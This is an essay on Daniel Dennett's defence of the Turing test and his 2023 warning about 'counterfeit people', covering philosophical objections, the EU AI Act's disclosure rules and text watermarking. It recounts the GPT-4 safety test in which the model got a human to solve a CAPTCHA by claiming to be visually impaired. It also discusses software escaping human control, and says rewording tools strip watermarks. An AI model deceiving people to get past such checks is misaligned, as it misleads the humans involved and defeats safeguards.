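# Daniel Dennett on the Turing test and counterfeit people

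## The Turing test and Dennett's 1985 defence of it

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher of mind who spent most of his career at Tufts University. He wrote about consciousness, free will and evolution for a wide public, and he kept returning to the question of what would show that a machine can think. In 1985 he defended the Turing test as a good enough answer. In 2023, when chatbots were passing for people online, he called them "counterfeit people" and wanted their makers punished.

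The test comes from a paper that the British mathematician Alan Turing published in 1950. Turing began with a party game in which an interrogator types questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. In the version most people know, a judge chats by text with a human and a computer and must say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes. People often mistake this forecast for the pass mark. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) describes a stricter standard, in which the judge must do no better than chance over repeated rounds for the machine to pass.

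Dennett already had a view of minds when he wrote about the Turing test. It was based on what he called the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, when a woman at a bus stop puts out her arm as a bus approaches, anyone watching expects her to get on, because she evidently wants to travel and believes the driver will stop for a signal. They don't need to know anything about her neurons. Dennett used the term "intentional system" for anything, including a chess computer, whose behaviour this method predicts well, and he denied that having beliefs requires any further inner ingredient.

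### A way to end an argument

Dennett's essay *Can Machines Think?* was published in 1985 in *How We Know*, a volume of conference lectures. It reached a larger audience when the inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted it in a popular collection, Kurzweil (1990), *The age of intelligent machines*. The essay opens by complaining that Turing had meant to end a sterile debate but had instead fed it for thirty-five years. In Dennett's account, Turing meant the test to be "nothing more than a philosophical conversation-stopper". Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, copied out the passage containing this phrase for an early AI mailing list.

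The idea is that two people who will never agree on what thinking *is* might still agree on a feat so difficult that anything able to do it must be thinking. They can then set their disagreement aside and see whether anyone can build a machine that does it. Dennett compared the test to orchestra auditions held behind a screen. The screen hides the player's looks, which might sway the jury, but lets the jury hear the playing, which it ought to judge. Typed conversation likewise hides a machine's lack of skin and eyes while revealing its wit, knowledge and blunders.

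On this reading, the test is a poor research tool, and Turing never offered it as one. A pass or a fail would reveal little about which theory of memory or grammar is correct. The test isn't a definition of thinking either, because passing is sufficient to show that something thinks but not necessary. A chimpanzee, or a person who can neither read nor type, would fail at once whether or not they think.

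In *Turing's Brainchild*, a late introduction to Turing's paper, Dennett called the proposal "just scientific", since whatever thinking is, it ought to have effects that people can observe. He disagreed with the many readers who have taken Turing for a behaviourist, someone who holds that there is nothing to the mind beyond behaviour. He compared the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a doubtful call about whether the ball went through into one that nobody disputes.

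### Great cities and quick probes

Dennett used an analogy to explain how an hour of chat could reveal so much. Suppose a traveller wants to know whether a city is a great city without living there for a few years to find out. Dennett's shortcut was to ask whether, on a day picked at random, a visitor could hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat *quenelles de brochet à la Nantua* (a French dish of pike dumplings) for lunch. None of this makes a city great, but a place that offers all of it almost certainly has the rest as well, such as the money, the crowds and the other restaurants, because places without those things don't offer everything on the list.

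A town could deliberately pass this test without being a great city. In Dennett's example, the chamber of commerce of Great Falls, Montana, hires some musicians, a basketball team and a quenelle chef, and rents a cheap Rembrandt. Dennett did not think this refuted the test, because nobody has a reason to go to that much trouble and the test was not meant to define greatness.

But people have good reason to build machines just to pass the Turing test, so it needs better protection than the great-city test does. Dennett relied on what he called the quick-probe assumption, that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. Each of the judge's questions is a quick, shallow probe, but Dennett assumed that a machine would have no easy way to prepare for all the questions that could come up in conversation.

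Descartes wrote in 1637 that one could imagine a machine that utters words, and even cries out when touched, but never one that could arrange its words to answer whatever people said to it. Dennett credited him in 1988 with anticipating the Turing test. Turing and Descartes agree about how hard the feat is but disagree about whether a machine could manage it.

Dennett's best illustration is a pair of sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd:

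*The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence.*

*The committee denied the group a parade permit because they feared violence.*

"They" refers to the group in the first sentence and the committee in the second. The sentences have the same grammar and differ by only one verb, so no rule of grammar can give the right answer for both. A rule that "they" means the last plural thing mentioned fails on one of them, and so does the opposite rule. A reader works out the answer by knowing that committees issue permits partly to keep the peace, that groups march to promote something, and that officials who expect trouble tend to say no. Answering the judge's question about who "they" are therefore takes a good deal of political common sense, even though the question isn't about politics.

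Guessing gets a machine through one such question half the time. It gets through ten in a row about once in a thousand tries (1 in 2¹⁰, or 1,024), and a judge can make up new ones all afternoon, about parades or soup or somebody's divorce. (Large language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, now handle sentences like these with ease.)

Put as premises, Dennett's argument runs like this:

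1. A machine that passes the unrestricted test, with no limit on the topic or on the judge's tactics, can respond sensibly to whatever a determined judge thinks of asking.
2. Nothing could do that without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. This is the quick-probe assumption.
3. Anything that can do all those things thinks, by the standards people apply to one another.
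4. So anything that passes the unrestricted test thinks.

Philosophers who reject the third premise hold that a machine could do everything right and still have no mind. The most famous example is John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese questions by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. In Shieber's comparison, Searle's side thinks of intelligence as something like a cold, which a boy can fake by coughing and moaning. Dennett's side thinks of it as something like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has just chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say that he is only faking it.

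The second premise is more open to challenge than the first because it is a claim about what kinds of machine there could be, and such claims can turn out false. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges it with a story about a school inspector. The pupils answer the inspector's questions brilliantly, but it emerges that the principal knew what was coming and that the school has taught nothing except eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart operas for three years. It would be astonishing if a machine built to track rats happened to pass a Turing test, but a machine built to pass Turing tests has, like the pupils, been prepared for the test.

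This case is like Great Falls, except that the school has a motive. Dennett can reply that the inspector asked the same few questions every time, which an unrestricted judge doesn't have to do. The strength of that reply depends on whether the ability to talk about anything is a narrow skill that could be drilled on its own, as the school drilled Mozart. Dennett thought it was obviously not that kind of skill.

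### The machine that looks everything up

Ned Block, a philosopher then at MIT, published the most persistent objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every conversation a judge could conduct in an hour of typing. For each thing the judge might type at each point, programmers have written one sensible reply, perhaps the one Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would have given. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It passes any test of up to an hour without working anything out. Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster" and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal process that produces it.

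Dennett replied that no such machine could exist. The possibilities multiply at every turn, which computer scientists call combinatorial explosion, so the table would be too large to build or search.

A small calculation shows how fast. Say the judge has only *b* sensible things to type at each turn. The table needs a reply for every possible history, so after *n* turns it holds

*b* + *b*² + … + *b*ⁿ

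entries, and the last term swamps the others. Let *b* be 1,000, which is absurdly low for English. Two turns take about a million entries and ten turns take about 10³⁰. By the twenty-seventh turn the table has 10⁸¹ entries, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰), and the judge may not have finished half the hour.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) tried to be more realistic by limiting the judge to 500 characters a turn and mostly to the 10,000 most common English words. Those limits still allow about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at a single turn. He estimates that the whole table for an interview of fifty exchanges would have about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries (multiplying 367 by 50 gives an exponent of 18,350, but the difference hardly matters at this scale).

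Block anticipated the objection. He said his claim was about what is possible in principle, and that for all anyone knew, matter in some region of the universe might be infinitely divisible, which would let the whole table fit inside something the size of a head. So the two sides can seem to be arguing about different things, one about logic and the other about engineering.

Shieber calculated that Block's point barely weakens the test. He grants that the table machine is conceivable and that it would not be intelligent. But a machine that has memorised its replies needs storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so limited storage limits how long it can keep talking. Shieber set a deliberately generous upper limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits on the information the universe could hold. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 670, and English carries roughly one bit of information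 per character, so a table the size of the universe would run out after about 670 characters, or 140 words. That takes under a minute to speak, or three and a half minutes to type at 40 words a minute, which is still within Turing's five. Even if the limit were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, a conversation of about 800 words would exhaust the table.

A judge sees only a few conversations, and a much smaller table might happen to cover those, so Shieber turns to statistics. The share of randomly chosen conversations that a machine can handle is a guide to the share of all possible conversations it can handle. If it copes with three quarters of *k* randomly chosen conversations, the probability that it could cope with fewer than half of all possible conversations is less than e^(−*k*/16), or about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. Shieber's case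 then rests on a proof with a tiny chance of error and an assumption about physics that is very hard to doubt. Shieber claims only that this refutes Block's argument, not that passing is enough for intelligence, since some other argument against that might still succeed.

McDermott instead questioned why everyone is so sure that the table is stupid. If a team of writers composed all its replies, the judge is really talking to the writers after a delay, and the machine is cheating. But suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind by running in a loop, in which it reads a remark, updates its beliefs and answers. Software engineers routinely "unroll" such loops, replacing a repeated step with a longer list of explicit cases so that the program runs faster. Completely unrolling the Aunt Bertha program for a one-hour conversation produces Block's table. Each step of the unrolling is mechanical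 and preserves the program's behaviour, and McDermott could find no step at which the intelligence was lost.

This argument is clever but less secure than Shieber's. Many small changes can add up to a large one even if no single change is decisive, as when a man goes bald hair by hair. Somebody could fairly say that the thinking happened while the program was being unrolled, and that the table only stores the results. McDermott considers and rejects a version of this objection, but his argument depends on the reader sharing his feeling that nothing was lost along the way.

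Dennett's position doesn't depend on who is right about that. Block's table refutes the quick-probe assumption if the assumption covers every machine that anyone can coherently describe, but not if it covers only machines that could exist. The second reading is the natural one for a test that Turing meant people to run. McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who similarly argue that Turing needed his claim to hold only in the actual world. On this reading, Dennett's premise rests on facts about what engineers can build, and ruling out one impossibly large machine does not rule out every smaller shortcut.

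### PARRY and the cheap versions

All of this assumes a judge who is free to ask anything and is trying to catch the machine out. Without such a judge, a very simple program can do well. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues demonstrated this in the 1970s with PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients over a teletype link, and did about as well as chance at telling them apart.

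Dennett thought this proved very little, although some people counted it as passing the test. The psychiatrists interviewed PARRY as they would a patient, asking how he felt and who was bothering him. They had no reason to ask what a pronoun referred to in a sentence about a parade permit. The simulated paranoia also disguised PARRY's failures to understand, because a paranoid patient might likewise dodge a question, take offence or drag the conversation back to the Mafia.

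Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, made fun of the method in a 1974 letter to a computing journal. As a model of infantile autism, he proposed an electric typewriter that would not respond to anyone who addressed it. Colby's group later conceded part of the point. The subtitle of their 1980 paper on the experiment refers to "the limitations of Turing-like tests" as a measure of how good a simulation is.

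Dennett had tried his own test question on CYRUS, a program that the computer scientist Janet Kolodner wrote at Yale. CYRUS stored facts about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, and answered questions as if it were Vance. When asked whether his wife had ever met the wife of Israel's prime minister, it could work out that she had and name the state dinner where they met. Although this looked a lot like understanding, CYRUS could answer neither yes nor no when Dennett asked whether it had ever met a female head of state. It had records of the relevant people but could not infer from them that some were women. Dennett compared the large AI programs of the day to Potemkin villages, whose facades look like a real town as long as visitors keep to the planned route.

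According to Firschein, the essay concludes that the Turing test "in unadulterated, unrestricted form" is strong enough if the judge uses it well, and that weakened versions of it "are everywhere in the air". Dennett also put the first conclusion more boldly, defying anyone to improve on the test. The second reflected a practical worry that people would soon rely on expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice, after seeing them handle only the questions their makers had planned for. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest whose organisers asked the judges not to probe too sharply, later became a standard example of a weakened test.

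Dennett did not expect to see a machine pass the unrestricted test. The abstract of *Can Machines Think?*, reprinted with a new postscript (Dennett, 2004), describes the essay as "a prosthesis for the imagination", meant to show how huge the task is and how unlikely it is that any computer will ever manage it. In a later conversation, Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he said that people are "robots made of robots made of robots", so a conscious machine is possible in principle, "but we're not going to see it". That was a prediction about engineering, and the 1985 argument does not depend on it. If a machine did pass the unrestricted test, his prediction would be wrong, and his own premises would commit him to saying that the machine thinks.

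## Dennett's 2023 warning about counterfeit people

### From the Loebner Prize to "tools, not colleagues"

Dennett had watched people fall for chatbots when the programs were still crude. The Loebner Prize began in 1991, and he chaired the committee that ran it in its second, third and fourth years. In a foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test*, by Epstein, Roberts and Beber, he called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of Turing's test.

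The early contests limited each conversation to a single topic. The 1991 winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", so judges could take its irrelevant answers for jokes, much as psychiatrists had taken PARRY's evasions for paranoia. Five of the ten judges thought the program was a person. Some judges thought a woman answering questions about Shakespeare was a computer, apparently because she knew too much.

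In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), an essay for *WIRED* magazine, Dennett wrote that if the contests had taught anything, it was that very intelligent people are "readily taken in by simple tricks" when they don't know the shortcuts programmers use. His oldest example was Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that picked a keyword out of what someone typed and turned it into a question, as a psychotherapist might. Someone who mentioned an unhappy mother might be asked to say more about the family. Weizenbaum was dismayed that people thought they were having a heart-to-heart with the program, and Dennett thought he was right to worry.

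Dennett now suspected that the Turing test was partly to blame, and wrote that Turing's "brilliant idea" had perhaps "lured us into a trap". Turing had challenged engineers to fool a judge, and many had tried to do so by adding cute humanlike touches to hide how little their programs could do. Dennett wanted people in AI to condemn these touches as "false advertising". He thought the chief danger of the AI of the day was that people would mistake it for something much more capable and follow its advice on matters of life and death. He believed that anyone who encouraged more trust in a system than it deserved should be held morally and legally responsible.

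Dennett's slogan was "We're making tools, not colleagues," and he had an argument for keeping it that way. He once asked students at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. Even a robot that understood the clauses would have trouble making a credible promise, because a promise is credible partly when the person making it has something to lose. A robot with a backup copy loses very little if a court has it locked up or dismantled. Dennett compared such a robot to Superman, who is too invulnerable to make a promise anyone should rely on, and added that people with weekly backups might happily dive off a high bridge.

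He also proposed reversing the Turing test so that it tests the judge. Operators of powerful AI systems would need a licence, as pharmacists and crane operators do, and would get one only after showing that they could spot a system's gaps and overstepped boundaries. Dennett acknowledged that the training would be unpleasant. He called the capacity to resist treating an apparent person as a person "an ugly talent, reeking of racism or species-ism". He thought many people would find it repugnant to cultivate, and that even skilled operators would sometimes give in and befriend their tools.

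### The argument of 2023

*The Atlantic* published Dennett's essay "The Problem With Counterfeit People" in May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. That autumn, in the Tufts Now interview *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, he admitted that he had not seen large language models coming. He said he was giving almost all his energy to the subject and had just been to Santa Fe to give a talk whose whole point was "to scare the bejesus out of them".

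In 2019 he had mostly blamed companies for dressing up their products. By 2023 anybody could make a convincing impostor, and his tone changed accordingly. In the passages that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduced, he called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". The essay is short and moves fast, but its reasoning comes down to this:

1. A free society runs on trust. Its citizens have to be able to assume, most of the time, that they are dealing with real people and hearing something like the truth.
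2. People can hardly help taking the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly, and experts are no exception.
3. AI lets anybody make things that talk sensibly and pass for people online, cheaply and in large numbers.
4. Teaching people to detect the fakes would not be enough, because constant checking also damages trust.
5. Such software can copy itself and change, so it can evolve, and its makers may lose control of it.
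6. So the law must forbid both making counterfeit people and passing them on.

The second premise comes from Dennett's own philosophy. The intentional stance is normally an excellent habit, because until recently anything that could hold a conversation was a person. Counterfeit people exploit this habit, and understanding how they do it gives us little protection.

The fourth premise is the most original. Dennett asked readers to imagine friends and relatives asking them trick questions every time they tried to talk online. Everybody now has to use the quick probes he described in 1985 on everybody else, and even a real daughter has to be tested. Counterfeit people therefore do damage even when they fool no one.

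Dennett feared that counterfeit people would talk citizens into policies that made them even easier to manipulate, or that citizens would stop paying attention and become "passive and ignorant pawns". Democracy needs the informed consent of the governed, and he thought neither kind of citizen could give it. The systems would benefit the governments, companies and individuals that controlled them, which were already the most powerful.

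The legal philosopher John Danaher complained that it is hard to tell which loss Dennett feared most, since the essay moves between trust, freedom, democracy and civilisation. In *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, he supplied a premise to unify the argument, which is that the law should forbid, and severely punish, anything that risks destroying a foundation of civilisation such as democracy or freedom. That premise is far too strong as a general rule. A partisan newspaper puts some strain on democracy, but few people think its editor should be jailed. Dennett needs the narrower claim that the risk from counterfeit people is very large and that we would lose little by banning them. The second part is plausible, because a chatbot labelled as a chatbot can do nearly all the useful things that a disguised one can.

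Dennett explained the fifth premise mostly in the Tufts interview. He said that things evolve when they are copied with high fidelity and occasional mutations, and that software meets both conditions. Darwin had pointed out that the key to domesticating a species is controlling its reproduction. Rats, pigeons and bedbugs evolved to live alongside humans without anyone controlling their reproduction, and feral pigs escaped from people who had once controlled theirs. Dennett thought that software that reproduces outside human control already existed.

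His evidence for that was weak. He cited a safety test in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, got a human to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites) by pretending to be visually impaired. He said the model had worked out that it was being tested and "evaded control". But according to OpenAI, outside testers had set the task, and in early trials they found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself or gathering resources on its own. Still, evolution doesn't require programs to copy themselves unaided. If people keep copying and adapting the chatbots that hold their attention best, later chatbots will be better at holding attention, even if nobody plans it.

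### Marking the fakes

Dennett modelled his main remedy on anti-copying protection for banknotes. Many currencies carry the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings. Scanners and photocopiers with software that recognises the pattern stop copying when they find it. Dennett wanted AI companies to build similar marks into whatever their systems produce, and the makers of phones, computers and televisions to install software that would interrupt a fake message with a warning. He admitted that the banknote system isn't foolproof, but said that beating it is more trouble than it's worth for almost everyone.

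The marks were a way to enforce a rule Dennett borrowed from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had called for a law requiring AI systems to disclose that they are AI. Dennett could demand both a ban and a labelling scheme in the same essay because a chatbot that discloses it is an AI isn't a counterfeit person, just as a banknote with SPECIMEN printed across it isn't counterfeit money.

Dennett called for severe penalties. He opposed capital punishment, but he wanted executives and their technicians to face possible life sentences, along with billions in restitution. Anyone who disabled a watermark, or passed on material that someone else had stripped of its mark, should expect "horrific penalties". He also wanted strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product does even if nobody can prove negligence or bad intent. This liability would extend to "the products of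 their products", in case the software evolved. He hoped insurers would then press the companies to make their chatbots easy to recognise. He had also looked to insurers for similar help in 2019, when he argued for licensing operators.

The comparison with banknotes has a flaw, though. The EURion pattern is printed on real banknotes and stops copiers from reproducing them, whereas Dennett's watermark would be on the fake. A forger would want to remove it because a counterfeit person looks more genuine without it.

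### Objections and replies

The philosopher Eric Schliesser, a former student of Dennett's who had commented on a draft of the essay, doubted its historical premise. In *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), he argued that counterfeit money had mainly hurt the sovereign, who needed control of the coinage to pay wages and collect taxes. Counterfeit money did society less harm, and sometimes helped trade when gold and silver were scarce. Governments stopped executing forgers in the nineteenth century, as power passed from monarchs to parliaments.

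Tim Worstall, commenting on Schliesser's post, distinguished two crimes that are confused in this history. One is making coins from cheap metal, which destroys confidence in the currency. The other is making coins from the proper metal but outside the royal mint, which costs the king his fee. Dennett's counterfeit people resemble the cheap coins, which did damage trust. Dennett's argument can also be made without the comparison, as Danaher does in his reconstruction, which leaves out money.

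Schliesser was more worried that a society frightened of impostors would accept constant surveillance to keep them out, and so lose the openness it was trying to protect. This is a fair warning, but Dennett's plan puts the burden on manufacturers, who would have to mark their machines. It does not require people to register or prove who they are. The danger grows if the marks don't work, because the obvious fallback is to make people show identification before they can speak online. Schliesser also wanted governments to start work on careful laws at once, so he disagreed with Dennett more about how to write the laws than about whether to have them.

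He also denied that democracy depends on informed consent, arguing that most voters in a large society know little about most questions, and that parties, the press, interest groups and civil servants make up for it. That description may well be right, but it doesn't help much against counterfeit people, since a newspaper has to know whether its sources exist and a party has to know whether the angry letters come from voters.

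Another reader of Schliesser's post couldn't see what AI added, since fraudsters already court lonely people on dating apps and some journalists already lie on television. This reader thought that people with a good sense of what is plausible still wouldn't be fooled. The best reply is that AI removes a limit on scale, because a human fraudster can keep up only so many romances at a time. Danaher points out that powerful people could always recruit armies of human helpers, but that AI gives them more control and lets them work on a much larger scale.

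The number of fakes matters especially to Dennett because of his point about the effort of checking. Nobody bothers to check if one stranger in 100,000 is a fake, but if one in three is, everybody has to, including the shrewd people who would never have sent the money. But this reply works only if fakes become common, which Dennett predicted without offering any figures.

Other commenters were reassured that a counterfeit person can't turn up for a date or speak in person at a school board meeting. Another replied that school boards moved their meetings to Zoom during the pandemic and some never entirely moved back.

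Danaher mainly asked whose interests the alarm serves. He cited several early studies in which generative AI helped less skilled and less experienced workers most, and in some cases hardly helped the highly skilled. He speculated that professors and other highly educated people, himself included, may fear the technology because it erodes their advantage, and that complaining about fake persons sounds more dignified. He conceded that this speculation does not refute Dennett's other fears.

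It leaves the proposed ban standing too. The workers in those studies gained by using AI as an assistant, and they would have gained just as much from an assistant with a label on it. Danaher's closing remark is more troublesome for Dennett. He doubts that the threat to freedom comes mainly from AI's resemblance to people, since many other kinds of AI can manipulate as well. A feed that chooses what someone reads has no need to pose as a friend. If that is right, a perfectly enforced ban on counterfeit people would remove only part of the danger Dennett described. (Some readers also accused him of contradicting his own theory of mind, which is a separate matter.)

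### Disclosure and watermarks in force

California already had a disclosure law when Dennett wrote. Since July 2019 it has been illegal there to use a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. The law is much narrower than what Dennett wanted, because it covers only commerce and elections and requires intent to deceive, which strict liability would not.

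The European Union has gone further. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI. Companies must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Businesses must visibly label any deepfakes they publish, and any AI-written text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review or editorial control.

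These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, and that extension has expired. EU law therefore now requires both disclosure and watermarks, the two measures Dennett called for in his essay three and a half years ago.

The Act differs from Dennett's proposal mostly in who has to obey and what the penalties are. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, a much lighter penalty than life in prison. The Act exempts people acting in a private capacity, even if they make deepfakes and spread them on social media, whereas Dennett wanted to stop anybody from passing fakes along. A chatbot also needn't identify itself where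 its nature would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Commission wants companies to read that exception narrowly, which is wise if Dennett was right about how easily fluent talk wins people over.

It is unclear whether the marks will last. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice. A language model usually has several acceptable options for its next word, and the watermark uses a secret key to make some of them slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but a program with the key can count how often the favoured words appear.

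In a simple watermark, the key favours half of all words at each point, and marked text uses favoured words 60 per cent of the time. By chance, unmarked human prose will contain at least 12 favoured words in 20 about one time in four, but at least 120 in 200 only about once in 350. Short messages therefore provide very little evidence of whether text is marked. Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, reports that the drafters of the EU's code of practice set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, below which marking can harm the quality of the text. Most chat messages are shorter than that, and a counterfeit friend would operate mostly through chat.

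Watermarks in longer texts survive crude editing well. *ByteMark* (2026) tested this by deleting 15 per cent of the words from watermarked passages, or by inserting random tokens equal to 15 per cent of their length. After either edit, SynthID, Google's watermark, still scored a randomly chosen watermarked passage above a randomly chosen human-written one more than 99.8 per cent of the time. But a detector in practice needs a cut-off score, and one chosen for unedited text may miss more of the edited passages.

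Paraphrasing is far more destructive. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that 58 of 59 texts with a detected SynthID mark lost it after a freely available tool reworded them. The detector also wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human-written texts. Dennett had expected that removing the marks would be too much trouble for almost anyone. For text, rewording it once with a program usually removes them, so the EU's rule will mainly catch people who weren't trying to hide anything.

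Companies have begun watermarking text anyway. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note that Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and that Anthropic now watermarks text from every Claude model released after 2 August 2026, with no way for users to switch it off. They found that outsiders are poorly placed to check such systems, and they call for accredited audits and for detection that works across different companies' watermarks. Dennett's plan needed such shared detection from the beginning, since the rings on a banknote stop a photocopier only because its manufacturer installed software to detect them.

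## Whether the two positions are consistent

Some of the first readers of the *Atlantic* essay thought that Dennett had forgotten his own philosophy. He had argued for decades that anything that behaves enough like a thinker is one, and now he was calling machines fakes for behaving like people. Their complaint comes down to three claims, each of which he seems to have made:

1. Whatever passes the Turing test thinks.
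2. Counterfeit people pass the Turing test.
3. Counterfeit people are fakes.

These claims don't contradict each other as they stand. The first two imply that counterfeit people think, which contradicts the third only if nothing that thinks can be a fake person. Critics usually assume this. Dennett could avoid the contradiction by denying that the machines pass the Turing test, that every thinker is a person, or that "counterfeit" describes what a machine is like inside.

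### The case against him

One commenter at Daily Nous wondered what Dennett would say to somebody who had read his books and found it useful to treat counterfeit people as real. This commenter thought Dennett hadn't left himself "much principled ground to stand on". Another pointed out that for forty years Dennett had held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer predicts what it will do. This commenter said that if Dennett now wants to separate real believers from counterfeit ones, "he owes us some criteria". Tim Sommers, who writes for 3 Quarks Daily, raised the same objection in 2023, and Dennett replied.

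Noetic Engines' *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* bases the charge of inconsistency on Dennett's arguments against zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is a creature that matches a conscious human in every observable way but isn't conscious. Dennett thought the idea made no sense, because if nothing distinguishes the two creatures, then either both are conscious or neither is. For the essay, Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, was asked to comment on Dennett's arguments about zombies and counterfeit people. It replied that the arguments against zombies refuted his stance on AI, since a machine that behaved exactly like a human would have just as good a claim to an inner life.

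The first of these complaints uses the word "useful" too broadly. Dennett's criterion was about prediction. A lonely man may find it comforting to treat a chatbot as his girlfriend, and the company that runs it may profit, but that doesn't make "she loves me" a good guide to what the program will do next month. As another Daily Nous commenter pointed out, the danger arises because some people benefit when the rest of us take the machines for real people.

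The zombie argument has a different weakness, because it requires a machine that matches people in every respect, whereas Dennett was writing about machines that match them for a while.

### Passing for a while

Dennett wrote that counterfeit people can pass for real "in many of the new digital environments we have created". Dating apps and comment threads are such environments, and hardly anyone using them questions others as Turing's judge would. Dennett defended only the unrestricted test. By his standards, a bot that passes for human in a comment thread has passed a restricted test, which proves very little. The second of the three claims is therefore false, which resolves the contradiction.

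A long comment at Daily Nous, apparently the one Danaher credits to the philosopher David Wallace, explains why this fits Dennett's theory of mind. The intentional stance works extremely well on humans and hardly at all on thermostats. With ChatGPT it is "kind of helpful", the comment says, "but it gives out pretty quickly". Danaher makes much the same point on Philosophical Disquisitions. A reader of Andy Masley's blog compared counterfeit people to the answering machines in old comedies, which say hello so naturally that the caller starts chatting before realising it's a recording.

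This defence works only while the machines fail under sustained probing. "Gives out pretty quickly" describes ChatGPT in May 2023. If a later model held up however long a determined judge probed it, Dennett would have to say that it thinks, and he would need some other reason to call it a fake.

### Thinkers that aren't persons

Dennett replied to Sommers that LLMs "aren't persons, lacking higher order desires". This reply is hard to understand without an essay he published in 1976, when the closest things to chatbots were ELIZA and PARRY.

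In that essay Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood*, discussed six conditions that anything must meet to be a person in the moral sense, meaning someone with rights and responsibilities:

1. It is rational.
2. Others can ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to it.
3. Others take a certain attitude towards it, and their doing so helps to make it a person.
4. It can return that attitude, which requires beliefs and desires about other beliefs and desires.
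5. It can communicate in language.
6. It is conscious in a special way, which Dennett took to be self-consciousness.

The first three conditions go together, and anything that meets them is an intentional system. They are so easy to meet that Dennett counted a potted ivy that grows round a corner because it "wants" the light. Each later condition depends on the one before it. A bird that feigns a broken wing to lure a fox away from its nest meets the fourth, because the best explanation of the trick includes the false belief the bird wants the fox to have.

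Dennett thought language required more. He followed the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker means something only if he intends the hearer to recognise his intention. Dennett's example is a man who leaves out the china his daughter has broken so that his wife will see it. The man wants his wife to believe something, but he hasn't told her anything, because his plan works even if she doesn't realise he left the china out on purpose.

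For the sixth condition Dennett drew on Harry Frankfurt, who thought that persons are distinctive in caring which of their own desires they act on. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and may argue with herself, threaten herself and bribe herself until she stops wanting them. Dennett thought this takes real self-consciousness, because she has to find out what she wants before she can try to change it. The "higher order desires" in his reply to Sommers are almost certainly desires about one's own desires. He can't have meant any desire about a mind, since he had already said the bird had those.

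If this is right, an LLM could have beliefs, and could even think, without being a person. The Noetic Engines essay, whose author exchanged emails with Dennett, concludes that he allowed for conscious non-persons too. Schliesser points out that persons share whatever is true of all intentional systems, but also have many properties that some intentional systems lack.

The 1976 essay counts being treated as a person as one of six necessary conditions for being one. Critics could have argued from this, though most did not, that people who confide in a chatbot might be helping to make it a person. But treating a chatbot as a person would not satisfy the other five conditions.

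The essay doesn't exclude machines as such. Dennett wrote that dignity doesn't depend on having been "born of woman or born at all". He thought that programmers typing Fortran, an early programming language, weren't communicating with the computer in Grice's sense, because they didn't need it to recognise their intentions, but he added that future computers might be different. So his claim that LLMs lack higher-order desires is an empirical claim about the models of 2023.

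Readers of Masley's blog argued, apparently in 2025, about whether the label "counterfeit people" still fit LLMs. One described "void", an LLM agent on the social network Bluesky that had stored months of its public conversations and looked up the relevant ones before replying. This reader also thought that LLMs had some awareness of their own limits, and that the reasons for calling such agents counterfeit were getting weaker. Another replied that ChatGPT still got stuck in loops when asked for the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, and that chatbots present themselves as having goals that will last for months or years when they don't.

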